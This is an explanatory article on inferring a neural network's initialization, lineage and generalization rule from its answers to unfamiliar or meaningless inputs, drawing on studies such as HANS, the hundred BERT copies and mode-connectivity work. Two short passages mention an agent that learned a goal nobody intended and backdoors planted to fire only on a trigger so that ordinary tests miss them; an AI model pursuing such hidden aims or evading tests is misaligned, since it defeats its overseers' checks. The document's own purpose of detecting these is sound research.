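# Identifying a neural network's origin and generalization strategy from its responses to unfamiliar inputs

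## What can a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs be used to infer?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Networks that agree on the kind of data they learned from often disagree on inputs unlike that data, and researchers use these disagreements as evidence about the networks. The evidence can help them infer a network's random starting point, the earlier model it was made from, or the rule it follows where its examples gave no guidance. Researchers call a measurable pattern in a model's behaviour or internals a fingerprint if it helps identify the model or the family it belongs to.

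Origin matters because developers routinely adapt large language models (networks that continue a piece of text) and pass them on. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *SetPrint* that it is then difficult to tell whether a deployed model derives from a given source. The rule a network has learned matters because the network can do well throughout training while pursuing an aim nobody wanted, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Goal Misgeneralization*. A test on unfamiliar inputs might expose that aim before ordinary use does, and a 2023 proposal to stop dangerous training runs early is based on that hope.

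### How a network comes by its behaviour

A network passes numbers through layers of simple nodes. Each connection between nodes has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for any given input. To train the network, the developer runs a batch of examples through it and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next.

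Strictly speaking, language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in the networks that Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) examine in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. The first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the network and that training adjusts like any other weight. At the far end the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

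p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

A token whose logit exceeds another's by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely to come next. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

A network's weights start at random values, called the initialization, and its training examples usually arrive in random order. Computers generate this randomness from a number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same choices. In most training software one seed controls both the initialization and the data order, so two runs with different seeds differ in both. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Overall scores on standard tests barely changed between seeds, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their agreement,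 measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled near 0.5.

That comparison cannot show whether the initialization or the data order was responsible. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) separated these factors in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. They trained sets of three one-billion-parameter models on identical data and had each model continue the openings of ordinary web pages. They then trained a meta-classifier, a network that takes another model's responses as input and returns a judgement about that model, to identify which model wrote each text. Its accuracy was 46.1% when initialization and data order both differed and 39.9% when only initialization did, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The effect of initialization was small and shrank as training continued towards a trillion tokens. The experiment used familiar text, so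 it doesn't show how the same models would respond to unfamiliar inputs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build general-purpose models in stages. Pretraining exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and yields a base model. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as radiological images. The resulting model therefore descends from the base model and from the base model's initialization. Two models share a lineage when one descends from the other, or when both descend from the same trained weights or the same initialization. Distillation complicates this picture because developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and the student can come to imitate the teacher without receiving its weights.

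An investigator's access to a model determines what they can measure. With white-box access, they can see the weights and the activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the network runs. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. People who suspect that a commercial service runs on a copied model usually have only black-box access. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, but many return only the text. Han and colleagues describe identification from text alone as still challenging, partly because independently developed models can give similar responses.

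### Why the examples leave the rule open

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture the stars sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. One rule that fits is to go by shape. Another is to go by position. Both rules label every training picture correctly, and both also pass a test on new pictures made in the same way. Now put a star at the top left. The shape rule gives "star" and the position rule gives "moon". When Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on such pictures it learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing once position no longer went with category. Nothing in the training pictures could have told it that its makers had shape in mind.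 (Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller.)

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors whose average loss on fresh data of the same kind as the training data is about equally close to the minimum. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 holds for 3 and 7 and also for 8 and 2, so the equation alone doesn't determine x and y. If the training procedure responds only to this average loss, which predictor it returns depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues examined working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In each application, they found that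 performance on purpose-built tests varied with choices that left ordinary test scores unchanged.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even abundant training data need not remove the ambiguity. In their example, each training string is some number of a's followed by equally many b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. Two rules jointly describe these strings: the counts match, and no a ever follows a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the rule about order. A trained model could still make the counts match by adding two b's, but the training strings don't determine whether it will.

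The loss cannot settle this. Let p(x) be the true probability of a string x and q(x) the probability under the model. Training pushes down the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

Every string that begins with abaa has p(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the loss, and a model can reach a perfect score however it continues that prompt. Models trained in the normal way matched the counts of a's and b's on 43.7% of such rule-breaking prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. Two further models were trained with extra examples, helpful for one and misleading for the other. They reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on the same prompts. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

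*Position* argues that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still differ sharply on prompts with tiny probabilities, because those prompts contribute so little to the loss. Real text gives hardly any string a probability of exactly zero, so in principle the data do determine the model. In practice, though, models trained on the same data could still seem to differ in their answers to very unlikely prompts.

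A network's generalization strategy is the rule that describes its outputs on inputs for which the training data did not determine the answer. This definition covers only which outputs go with which inputs, not how the network computes them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used the term for fine-tuned text classifiers. On one task, one cluster of models treated sentences as unordered bags of words, while another relied on shortcuts based on syntax. The clusters lay in separate basins, which are regions of weight space where a straight line can join two networks without the loss rising.

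A generalization strategy can also concern goals. In an example from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level instead. The two goals nearly always required the same moves during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reports the first experimental demonstrations, uses the term "goal misgeneralization" only for agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, not for agents that simply fail. Someone can also deliberately plant a behaviour, called a backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests without the trigger miss it.

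### Unfamiliar inputs with and without a meaning

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the network's training data. The star in the wrong corner is a mild case that still has a right answer. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested language models on another question with a right answer: if the doctor visited the lawyer, does it follow that the lawyer visited the doctor? A model that reasons from sentence structure will answer no, while one that looks only for shared words will answer yes. Researchers who know which strategies are plausible can assemble a diagnostic set, which consists of many such inputs on which the candidate strategies give different answers.

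A noise input is an out-of-distribution input drawn at random with no intended meaning, such as a grid of random pixels or a string of random tokens. It has no right answer, so one can't mark a network's response as correct or incorrect, but can only record it and compare it with other networks' responses. A network trained on the star-and-moon pictures will label a field of grey static even though the static contains neither a star nor a position for one. Only experiments can show whether that label is related to the strategy the network uses on real pictures.

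The boundary between the two sorts of input is not always clear. For example, Han and colleagues take the opening words of programming questions and swap neighbouring letters in five of them. The result looks odd, but a person could still read it.

### Origin and strategy as separate targets

Responses to unfamiliar inputs might reveal a network's initialization, meaning the random weights it had before training. Li and colleagues ran random token sequences through an untrained network of 1.2 billion parameters. With seed 42, its most frequent prediction was token 23,062 at every sequence length they tried, and with seed 43 it was token 20,694. These results from untrained networks don't show whether such a preference lasts through training.

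Identifying a model's base model means finding the trained weights it came from. This is different from identifying its initialization, because two pretraining runs can start from the same random weights but see the data in different orders. Those two models share an initialization, but neither is the other's base model. A fine-tuned model shares both its initialization and its pretraining with its parent. If the two respond similarly to an unfamiliar input, the similarity may therefore come from the random weights or from something added during pretraining. Only pairs of models that share one but not the other can distinguish these explanations.

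Inferring a model's generalization strategy is a different task from inferring its origin, because models with the same origin can learn different rules. Suppose two hospital teams fine-tune the same base model to sort urgent letters from routine ones, using the same training letters in different orders. Every urgent letter in the training set mentions chest pain and comes from the cardiology clinic. One model learns to rely on the symptom and the other on the clinic. When a dermatologist writes about a patient with chest pain, only the first model marks the letter urgent. A lineage test would correctly show that the models share a parent, but the hospital would still not know which one to trust.

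Suppose two firms independently train spam filters from scratch, each with its own initialization and its own mail. In both collections, every spam message contains a link and no legitimate message does, so both filters learn to block anything with a link. Both will then wrongly block a colleague's note that links to a menu. An investigator who treated this shared mistake as proof of copying would falsely accuse one of the firms. A test's false positive rate is the share of unrelated or harmless models that it wrongly flags in this way.

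Both patterns occur in real networks. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on the same sentence pairs, and varied only the order of the data and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar pairs, but on swapped pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Because chance was 50%, this spread probably reflects different degrees of reliance on shared words rather than a clean split between two rules. Still, it arose among models that all came from the same pretrained model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks on strings of parentheses that fitted either a counting rule or a nesting rule. Networks with different initializations clustered around the same few rules, so a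 match between two of these networks is weak evidence about whether they started from the same weights.

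## Do networks that agree on familiar data follow different rules elsewhere?

Networks that agree on familiar data often follow different rules on unfamiliar data. The clearest evidence comes from a task simple enough that researchers can write down the competing rules exactly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks to label strings of parentheses true or false. The networks were transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compute how much weight each earlier position in the string gets when the layer updates the current one.

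Two rules fit the training strings equally well. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nested rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. Half the training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())", and half satisfied neither, like "(()(", so a network could get a perfect score with either rule. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but do not nest, so all of them are true under the equal-count rule and false under the nested rule.

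The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues tried three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 and 0.01), which shrinks the weights towards zero during training. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five seeds for the initialization and three for the order of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

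The networks fell into three clusters on the unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues scored every answer by the nested rule, so a network that counts gets 0%, and 66 of the 270 networks scored exactly that. A second cluster scored high, often around 90%, although only three networks followed the nested rule without exception. The third cluster, of about a dozen networks, followed a first-symbol rule, answering true if the string began with "(" and false if it began with ")". These networks scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings begin with ")". Their answers were nearly identical, which guessing would not produce.

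The first-symbol rule mislabels about half of the false training strings, so no network following it could have been right on more than 99% of familiar strings, as these networks were. The rule appeared only on unfamiliar inputs, and only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the rule early in training, and that later training overrode it only on familiar strings. Consistent with this, many one-layer networks did seem to follow the first-symbol rule before they switched to counting. If this explanation is right, even a complete record of a network's behaviour on familiar data might not reveal the rule it will use elsewhere.

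Li and colleagues interpret the clusters as evidence that rule-following is all-or-nothing. Their results support this more strongly for shallow networks than for deep ones. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned to count. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting, and the scores of three-layer networks varied greatly. Only 53% of all the networks reached a score of at most 20% or at least 80% and stayed there. The rest include the first-symbol networks and many that no simple rule describes well.

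The out-of-distribution score also depended on chance, with initialization and data order having about equally large effects. Varying one of them often changed the score by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. Networks with the same initial weights can therefore learn different rules if they see the examples in a different order.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

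Li and colleagues tested whether an investigator with white-box access could find the rule without any unfamiliar inputs, by looking at where the attention heads put their weight on familiar strings. They defined the depth at a position as the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. In "())(" the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. If the depth is negative anywhere, the string does not nest. They called a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated the negative-depth positions from the others in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

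These heads predicted fairly well which rule a network followed. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nested rule. Among deeper networks, those with a hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nested rule. Depth and weight decay influence both the heads and the rule and might have explained this link, so Li and colleagues also compared networks that shared those settings. In every setting where outcomes varied, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of the networks with one. The two groups still overlapped in some settings, so whether a network has a hierarchical head is evidence of which rule it follows, but not proof.

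The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head weight all earlier positions equally, a test known as ablation. In networks whose heads singled out negative depths, the nested score fell, as expected if those heads caused the behaviour. The more common type of head favoured positions whose depth had the same sign as the depth at the end of the string. In networks with that type, ablation raised the nested score, so the heads interfered with the nested rule even though their presence predicted it. Because the ablation changed every head at once, it cannot show which of them was responsible, but switching off single heads gave a weaker version of the same pattern.

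On familiar strings, the same ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.5% on average. A researcher who had tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered in these networks.

### Choosing inputs that separate the rules

An investigator with only black-box access depends on choosing the right inputs. Two four-character strings are enough to separate the three rules:

| String | Equal-count | Nested | First-symbol |
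|---|---|---|---|
| "())(" | true | false | true |
| ")(()" | true | false | false |

The first string separates nesting from the other two rules, and the second separates counting from the other two, so each rule produces a different pair of answers. A network that answered false to the first string and true to the second would be following none of the three rules.

Two rules can't be told apart if they give the same answers to every probe. Since k yes/no probes can produce 2^k patterns of answers, they can separate at most 2^k rules. Three or four candidates need at least two probes, and a thousand need at least ten. Reaching this limit takes probes that each split the remaining candidates roughly in half. No number of familiar strings can separate counting from nesting, because the two rules agree on all of them.

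The limit applies to a list of candidate rules drawn up in advance, which may not include the true rule. Suppose a network answers true to "())(" and false to ")(()". The first-symbol rule fits, but so does a rule that gives true whenever the *last* symbol is "(". Testing a third string, "())(()", would separate the two rules because it begins with "(" and ends with ")". Real networks also occasionally deviate from the rules they otherwise follow, which is another reason to use many strings.

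When the candidates are actual models and nobody has written their rules down, a computer can search for inputs that divide them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte did this for image classifiers in *Controversial Stimuli* (2020). Their program adjusted an image until one classifier confidently gave it one label and a second classifier confidently gave it another. In simplified form, the search looks for the image x that maximizes

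min( p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) ),

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that classifier A gives to label a, p_B(b | x) is the probability that classifier B gives to label b, and a and b are different labels. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities forces the search to make both classifiers confident. People then labelled the images. At most one classifier can match a person's label, so each image counts against at least one of them as a model of human vision. This kind of search finds disagreements that nobody thought to look for, although it can end on images that look like noise and have no right answer.

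Researchers can also build a diagnostic set by hand. The best-known example for language is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed to detect shortcuts in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It targets three:

- Lexical overlap: accept the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. This wrongly gets from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
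- Subsequence: accept it if it is an unbroken run of words from the first. This wrongly gets from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- Constituent: accept it if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This wrongly gets from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs and the usual training set for this task, does little to discourage these shortcuts. It contains 2,158 pairs for which lexical overlap gives the right answer and only 261 for which it fails. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a network could learn a separate rule about the word "not" for these pairs and keep the shortcut.

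HANS has 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs made from each. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half. To avoid failures for unrelated reasons, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test needs. They also chose nouns that make sense in either role, so that plausibility would not hint at the answer. They then tested four networks, including BERT. In most cases where the shortcuts mislead, the networks scored below 10%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so scores this low suggest systematic errors.

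### One hundred copies of BERT

Those results were from single training runs, so they could not show whether the failures came from the architecture or the particular run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues studied that question using their 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT. On familiar pairs, two randomly chosen copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs, and all 100 were wrong on another 526.

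The copies differed in accuracy on HANS, but only on some kinds of sentence. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Kind of pair | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Lexical overlap, with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
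| Lexical overlap, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Every copy failed on the passive sentences, so those sentences don't show how the copies differ. Prepositional phrases separate the copies best, with pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager".

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights, so networks that share all of their pretraining can still learn different strategies. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the copies would vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated. They attributed the variation to the existence of many solutions with equally low loss, with small chance differences in training determining which one each copy reaches.

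### Do the strategies occupy different regions of weight space?

Juneja and colleagues studied whether differences in strategy among the same 100 networks correspond to positions in weight space. Two networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so they can be mixed weight by weight. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the mixture αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ moves along a straight line from the second network to the first as α goes from 0 to 1. Every point on the line is a network whose loss can be measured.

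The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss on this line rises above a straight-line estimate from its two ends:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ( αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂) ) ].

Barrier height can miss a rise in loss between two low regions. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The barrier height is zero because the loss never exceeds the 0.50 at the ends. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height on any part of the line. The convexity gap here is 0.15, because the loss rises from 0.30 at the second point to 0.45 at the third, then returns to 0.30 at the fourth.

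They calculated this gap for every pair of networks from the loss on 512 familiar sentence pairs, and grouped the networks so that gaps within a group were small, which produced two clusters. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, the 12 networks in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% and those in the larger cluster averaged 30.1%. But networks that did well on the constituent pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster, so the clusters differ in more than quality. Juneja and colleagues therefore match the smaller cluster to the bag-of-words strategy and the larger one to the shortcuts based on syntax. They also found two clusters among networks that judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and those clusters also differed on questions with scrambled word order.

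Clusters and strategies match less closely than later accounts suggest. Juneja and colleagues claim only that the clusters account for some of the low HANS scores. They also found a gradual relationship within clusters, with networks near the boundary behaving a little more like the other group. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), however, describes splitting the networks by HANS score as essentially equivalent to splitting them by basin.

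They also point out that the clusters differed on familiar data. Average accuracy on familiar sentence pairs was 84.4% in the larger cluster and 83.9% in the smaller. Accuracy varied so little within each cluster that this half-point gap amounts to 2.5 standard deviations. For the question pairs, the clusters differed by 7 standard deviations in their familiar scores but only 2.4 in their scores on scrambled questions. The clusters in that task may therefore reflect a difference that the scrambled questions capture poorly. Juneja and colleagues also measured familiar performance and convexity gaps on the same validation set, which could exaggerate the link between the two.

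Networks tended to settle into a cluster before training ended. Juneja and colleagues followed the question-pair networks through fine-tuning and found that those near the centre of a cluster moved further in, while some near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted to the larger one. A network's cluster partway through training is therefore a clue to its final strategy, which interests people who want to stop bad runs early.

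Other training set-ups did not reproduce the clear division. RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and longer pretraining, did better on HANS and showed no clear clusters. On a test of grammatical acceptability, only one network out of 48 differed from the rest, and it generalized better. The clusters also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues first trained the classifier on top of BERT and then trained the whole network.

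### Barriers between networks that behave identically

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function, because their nodes may be in a different order. For example, one network might have two non-negative inputs, x and y, and two nodes in its middle layer. The first node copies x, the second copies y, and the output is the first minus the second. In another network, the first node copies y, the second copies x, and the output is the second minus the first. Both compute x − y for every input. Averaging their weights gives a halfway network in which each node receives half of x plus half of y. The weights leading to the output, 1 and −1 in one network and −1 and 1 in the other, average to zero. The halfway network therefore outputs zero for every input, so the line between the two original networks crosses a high barrier.

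In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed ways to undo such reorderings before drawing the line. ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55,109 possible reorderings, too many to try one by one. Their methods match nodes with similar activations or similar weights, then rearrange one network to fit the other. After this correction, they found a line with no barrier between two independently trained ResNet image classifiers. They also constructed a counterexample, a pair of solutions that no reordering connects, though ordinary training had not produced it.

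So the BERT clusters could be an accident of node order. Juneja and colleagues checked this by applying the methods of *Git Re-Basin* to the nodes within each attention head. They found the nodes already aligned, as expected of networks that all started from the same pretrained weights. The barriers between the clusters are therefore probably real, though the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a reordering that would remove them.

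Networks trained separately from scratch can differ in more than the order of their nodes. Doubling the weights leading into a node and halving those leading out often leaves the network's computation unchanged, and transformers have further symmetries of this kind, such as rotating the coordinates that all the layers share. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that symmetries can make the barrier between two solutions arbitrarily large in some networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) accounts for a wider set of symmetries and finds paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models.

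Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. The uncorrected barrier between two independently trained Pythia language models of 160 million parameters was 6.28. Matching similar weights lowered it only to 6.04. When they let a program adjust both models in ways that preserve each one's behaviour, the barrier dropped to 0.18. At a billion parameters, it dropped from 4.60 to 0.23. The barrier stayed much higher for the larger OLMo-7B, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization or the course of training may matter as well as size.

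An uncorrected barrier between independently trained networks is therefore poor evidence that they follow different rules. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that two models rely on different mechanisms if no low-loss line connects them. As the x − y example shows, this can hold only after correcting for symmetries. The absence of a barrier also does not prove that two models share a rule. Li and Shen chose their adjustments to lower the loss on ordinary encyclopedia text and measured the barrier on such text. Two models could show no barrier there and still diverge on unfamiliar prompts.

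A curved low-loss path may also connect two networks even when the straight line between them has a barrier. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found such paths between independently trained image classifiers of many types without rearranging any nodes. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, did the same for a model that generates images and one that matches images to captions. Juneja and colleagues had already found such a path between a BERT copy that relied on word overlap and one that did better. Along it, the loss on familiar pairs stayed nearly constant, while the loss on HANS rose to a peak partway. Continuous changes to a network's weights can therefore alter what it does on unfamiliar sentences while its performance on familiar ones stays steady.

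### The effect of the seed in larger models

BERT is small and old by current standards. Recent work gives some reason to hope that larger models, trained on more varied data, end up with the same strategy every time, but it also shows large differences between seeds.

The widest gap appears in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, where Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition system built on a language model of about 2 billion parameters, using six seeds and 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On new audiobook recordings, the percentage of words transcribed wrongly differed by only 0.04 points between the best and worst seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points. The seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. A larger version, with 8 billion parameters and three seeds,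 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with differences of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

As with the BERT copies, every run started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and the random disabling of nodes during training, a technique called dropout. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated four runs without dropout, 78% of the spread in their main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, remained. That points to data order, although small irregularities in how the hardware adds numbers may contribute. When they used 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed had less influence on most gaps between groups of speakers but still mattered for some. Error rates can show that the runs generalize differently, but identifying the rules they follow would require a diagnostic set like HANS, but for speech.

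Size seems to help models agree when researchers repeat all of pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. The models grew more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except for the smallest. Larger models reconverged faster. Agreement was better on frequent words than on rare ones. This fits the argument in *Position* that training does little to determine how models treat very unlikely text, though rare words are still much less unusual than the inputs in a diagnostic set.

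*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures how random initialization and data order each affect the final loss of models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only initialization did, and 0.0072 when only data order did. As in the parenthesis networks, varying either one alone produced nearly as much variation as varying both. However, the paper measured this loss only on familiar text.

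Differences between seeds can also be larger on specialized tests than on general ones. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), language models fine-tuned with three different seeds varied moderately in how strongly they showed human-like cognitive biases, and slightly less on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training 3-billion-parameter models on an artificial language before real text improves them. Across three seeds, the average score on standard tasks rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points, while the effect on a test of English grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A researcher who trained with only one seed could have concluded that the procedure either harms or improves a model's grammar.

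## What does a network output when its input means nothing?

Unlike the sentence pairs in HANS, noise inputs have no right answer, so a network's response to one is evidence only if it depends on something an investigator wants to know, such as the network's initialization or training data. Two findings about such responses seem to conflict. As inputs become stranger, trained networks often approach a fixed output that depends mostly on the training data. Untrained transformers also favour a few outputs when given random tokens, but those outputs depend on the random seed.

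### Drift towards the best constant guess

Suppose 70% of a classifier's training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs. If the classifier had to give the same answer to every picture, its loss would be lowest with a probability of 0.7 for cats and 0.3 for dogs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call such an answer the optimal constant solution. It is the output f that minimizes the average training loss,

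(1/N) Σ L(f, y(i)),

where N is the number of training examples, y(i) is the correct answer for example i and L is the loss. The input does not appear in the formula. For a classifier with the usual loss, the best constant is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that predicts a number and learns from squared errors, it is the average of the correct answers.

Kang and colleagues found that outputs tend to approach this constant as inputs move away from the training data. They used eight datasets, including photographs, faces, skin lesions and product reviews, and three loss functions. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its items from the training items. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 meant it separated them perfectly. The networks' outputs were generally closer to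 the constant when the score was higher. This held for natural changes, such as from photographs to sketches, and for artificial ones, such as added noise.

Kang and colleagues found evidence against the simpler explanation that outputs just shrink towards zero. That explanation is hard to rule out using a classifier with balanced classes, because logits near zero give equal probabilities, which are also the best constant guess. So the researchers trained some networks to predict both a number and the uncertainty around it. The best constant guess for these networks has a large uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became less familiar, which shrinking outputs would not explain.

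The mechanism involves the bias terms, which a layer adds to its result whatever the input. A layer computes Wφ + b, where W is its weights, φ is the incoming activations and b is its bias terms, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. In a trained network, the weights respond strongly only to the few directions that the training data uses. For example, a node with weights (3, 0) turns the activations (2, 0) into 6 but turns (0, 2) into 0, although both have the same length. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce activations that the weights respond to weakly, so the signal from the input shrinks from layer to layer and the bias terms determine most of the output.

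Kang and colleagues observed the signal shrinking in the later layers of networks that received rotated digits or noisy photographs. They also calculated that if the signal at a late layer were exactly zero, the networks' output would be close to the best constant guess. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) suggests how the bias terms come to encode this guess. In its experiments, the bias terms drove networks to learn the average of the correct outputs early in training.

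### Where the drift fails

Some unfamiliar inputs push outputs further from the constant. Kang and colleagues slightly altered pictures of digits in the direction that most increased a classifier's loss. These adversarial pictures were easy to distinguish from the training data, but they produced larger activations than ordinary digits did, and the outputs moved away from the constant.

The other exception involved actual noise. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved as expected when the photographs became blurry. But as Kang and colleagues added more impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, the network estimated higher and higher ages. They suspect that it learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, its response to noise came from a rule it used on real faces, and a network trained from a different seed might well have learned the same rule.

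The drift also depends on the kind of output. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² for numbers between −3 and 3. When given 200, one network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, because it continued in a nearly straight line rather than approaching a constant. Another network, whose nodes level off for large inputs, approached fixed values of about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The average of x² between −3 and 3 is 3, so a flat response is not necessarily the best constant guess. Rocha and colleagues conclude that such networks diverge when they have few inputs, no limit on their output and no normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers.

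Kang and colleagues also cite a result by Hein and colleagues that seems to contradict the drift. It shows that classifiers built with the common ReLU activation can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As an input is multiplied by ever larger factors, the network's logits and the gaps between them eventually grow in proportion. Random pixels, however, stay within the normal range of brightness, and Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size. A network may therefore respond very differently to numbers far outside that range than to ordinary static.

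### When different networks give the same answer

Two networks trained on the same data with the same loss have the same best constant guess. If both output it on extreme inputs, their responses will match even if they started from different seeds, so the match would not show that anyone had copied a network. Sending more noise would not help, since every further input would produce the same answer.

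Networks trained on the same data with different losses can have different default outputs. Kang and colleagues had a network either name one of ten classes for a picture or decline to answer, with a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Always naming the same class would give an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to decline. A network trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the pictures became noisier, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures kept naming classes.

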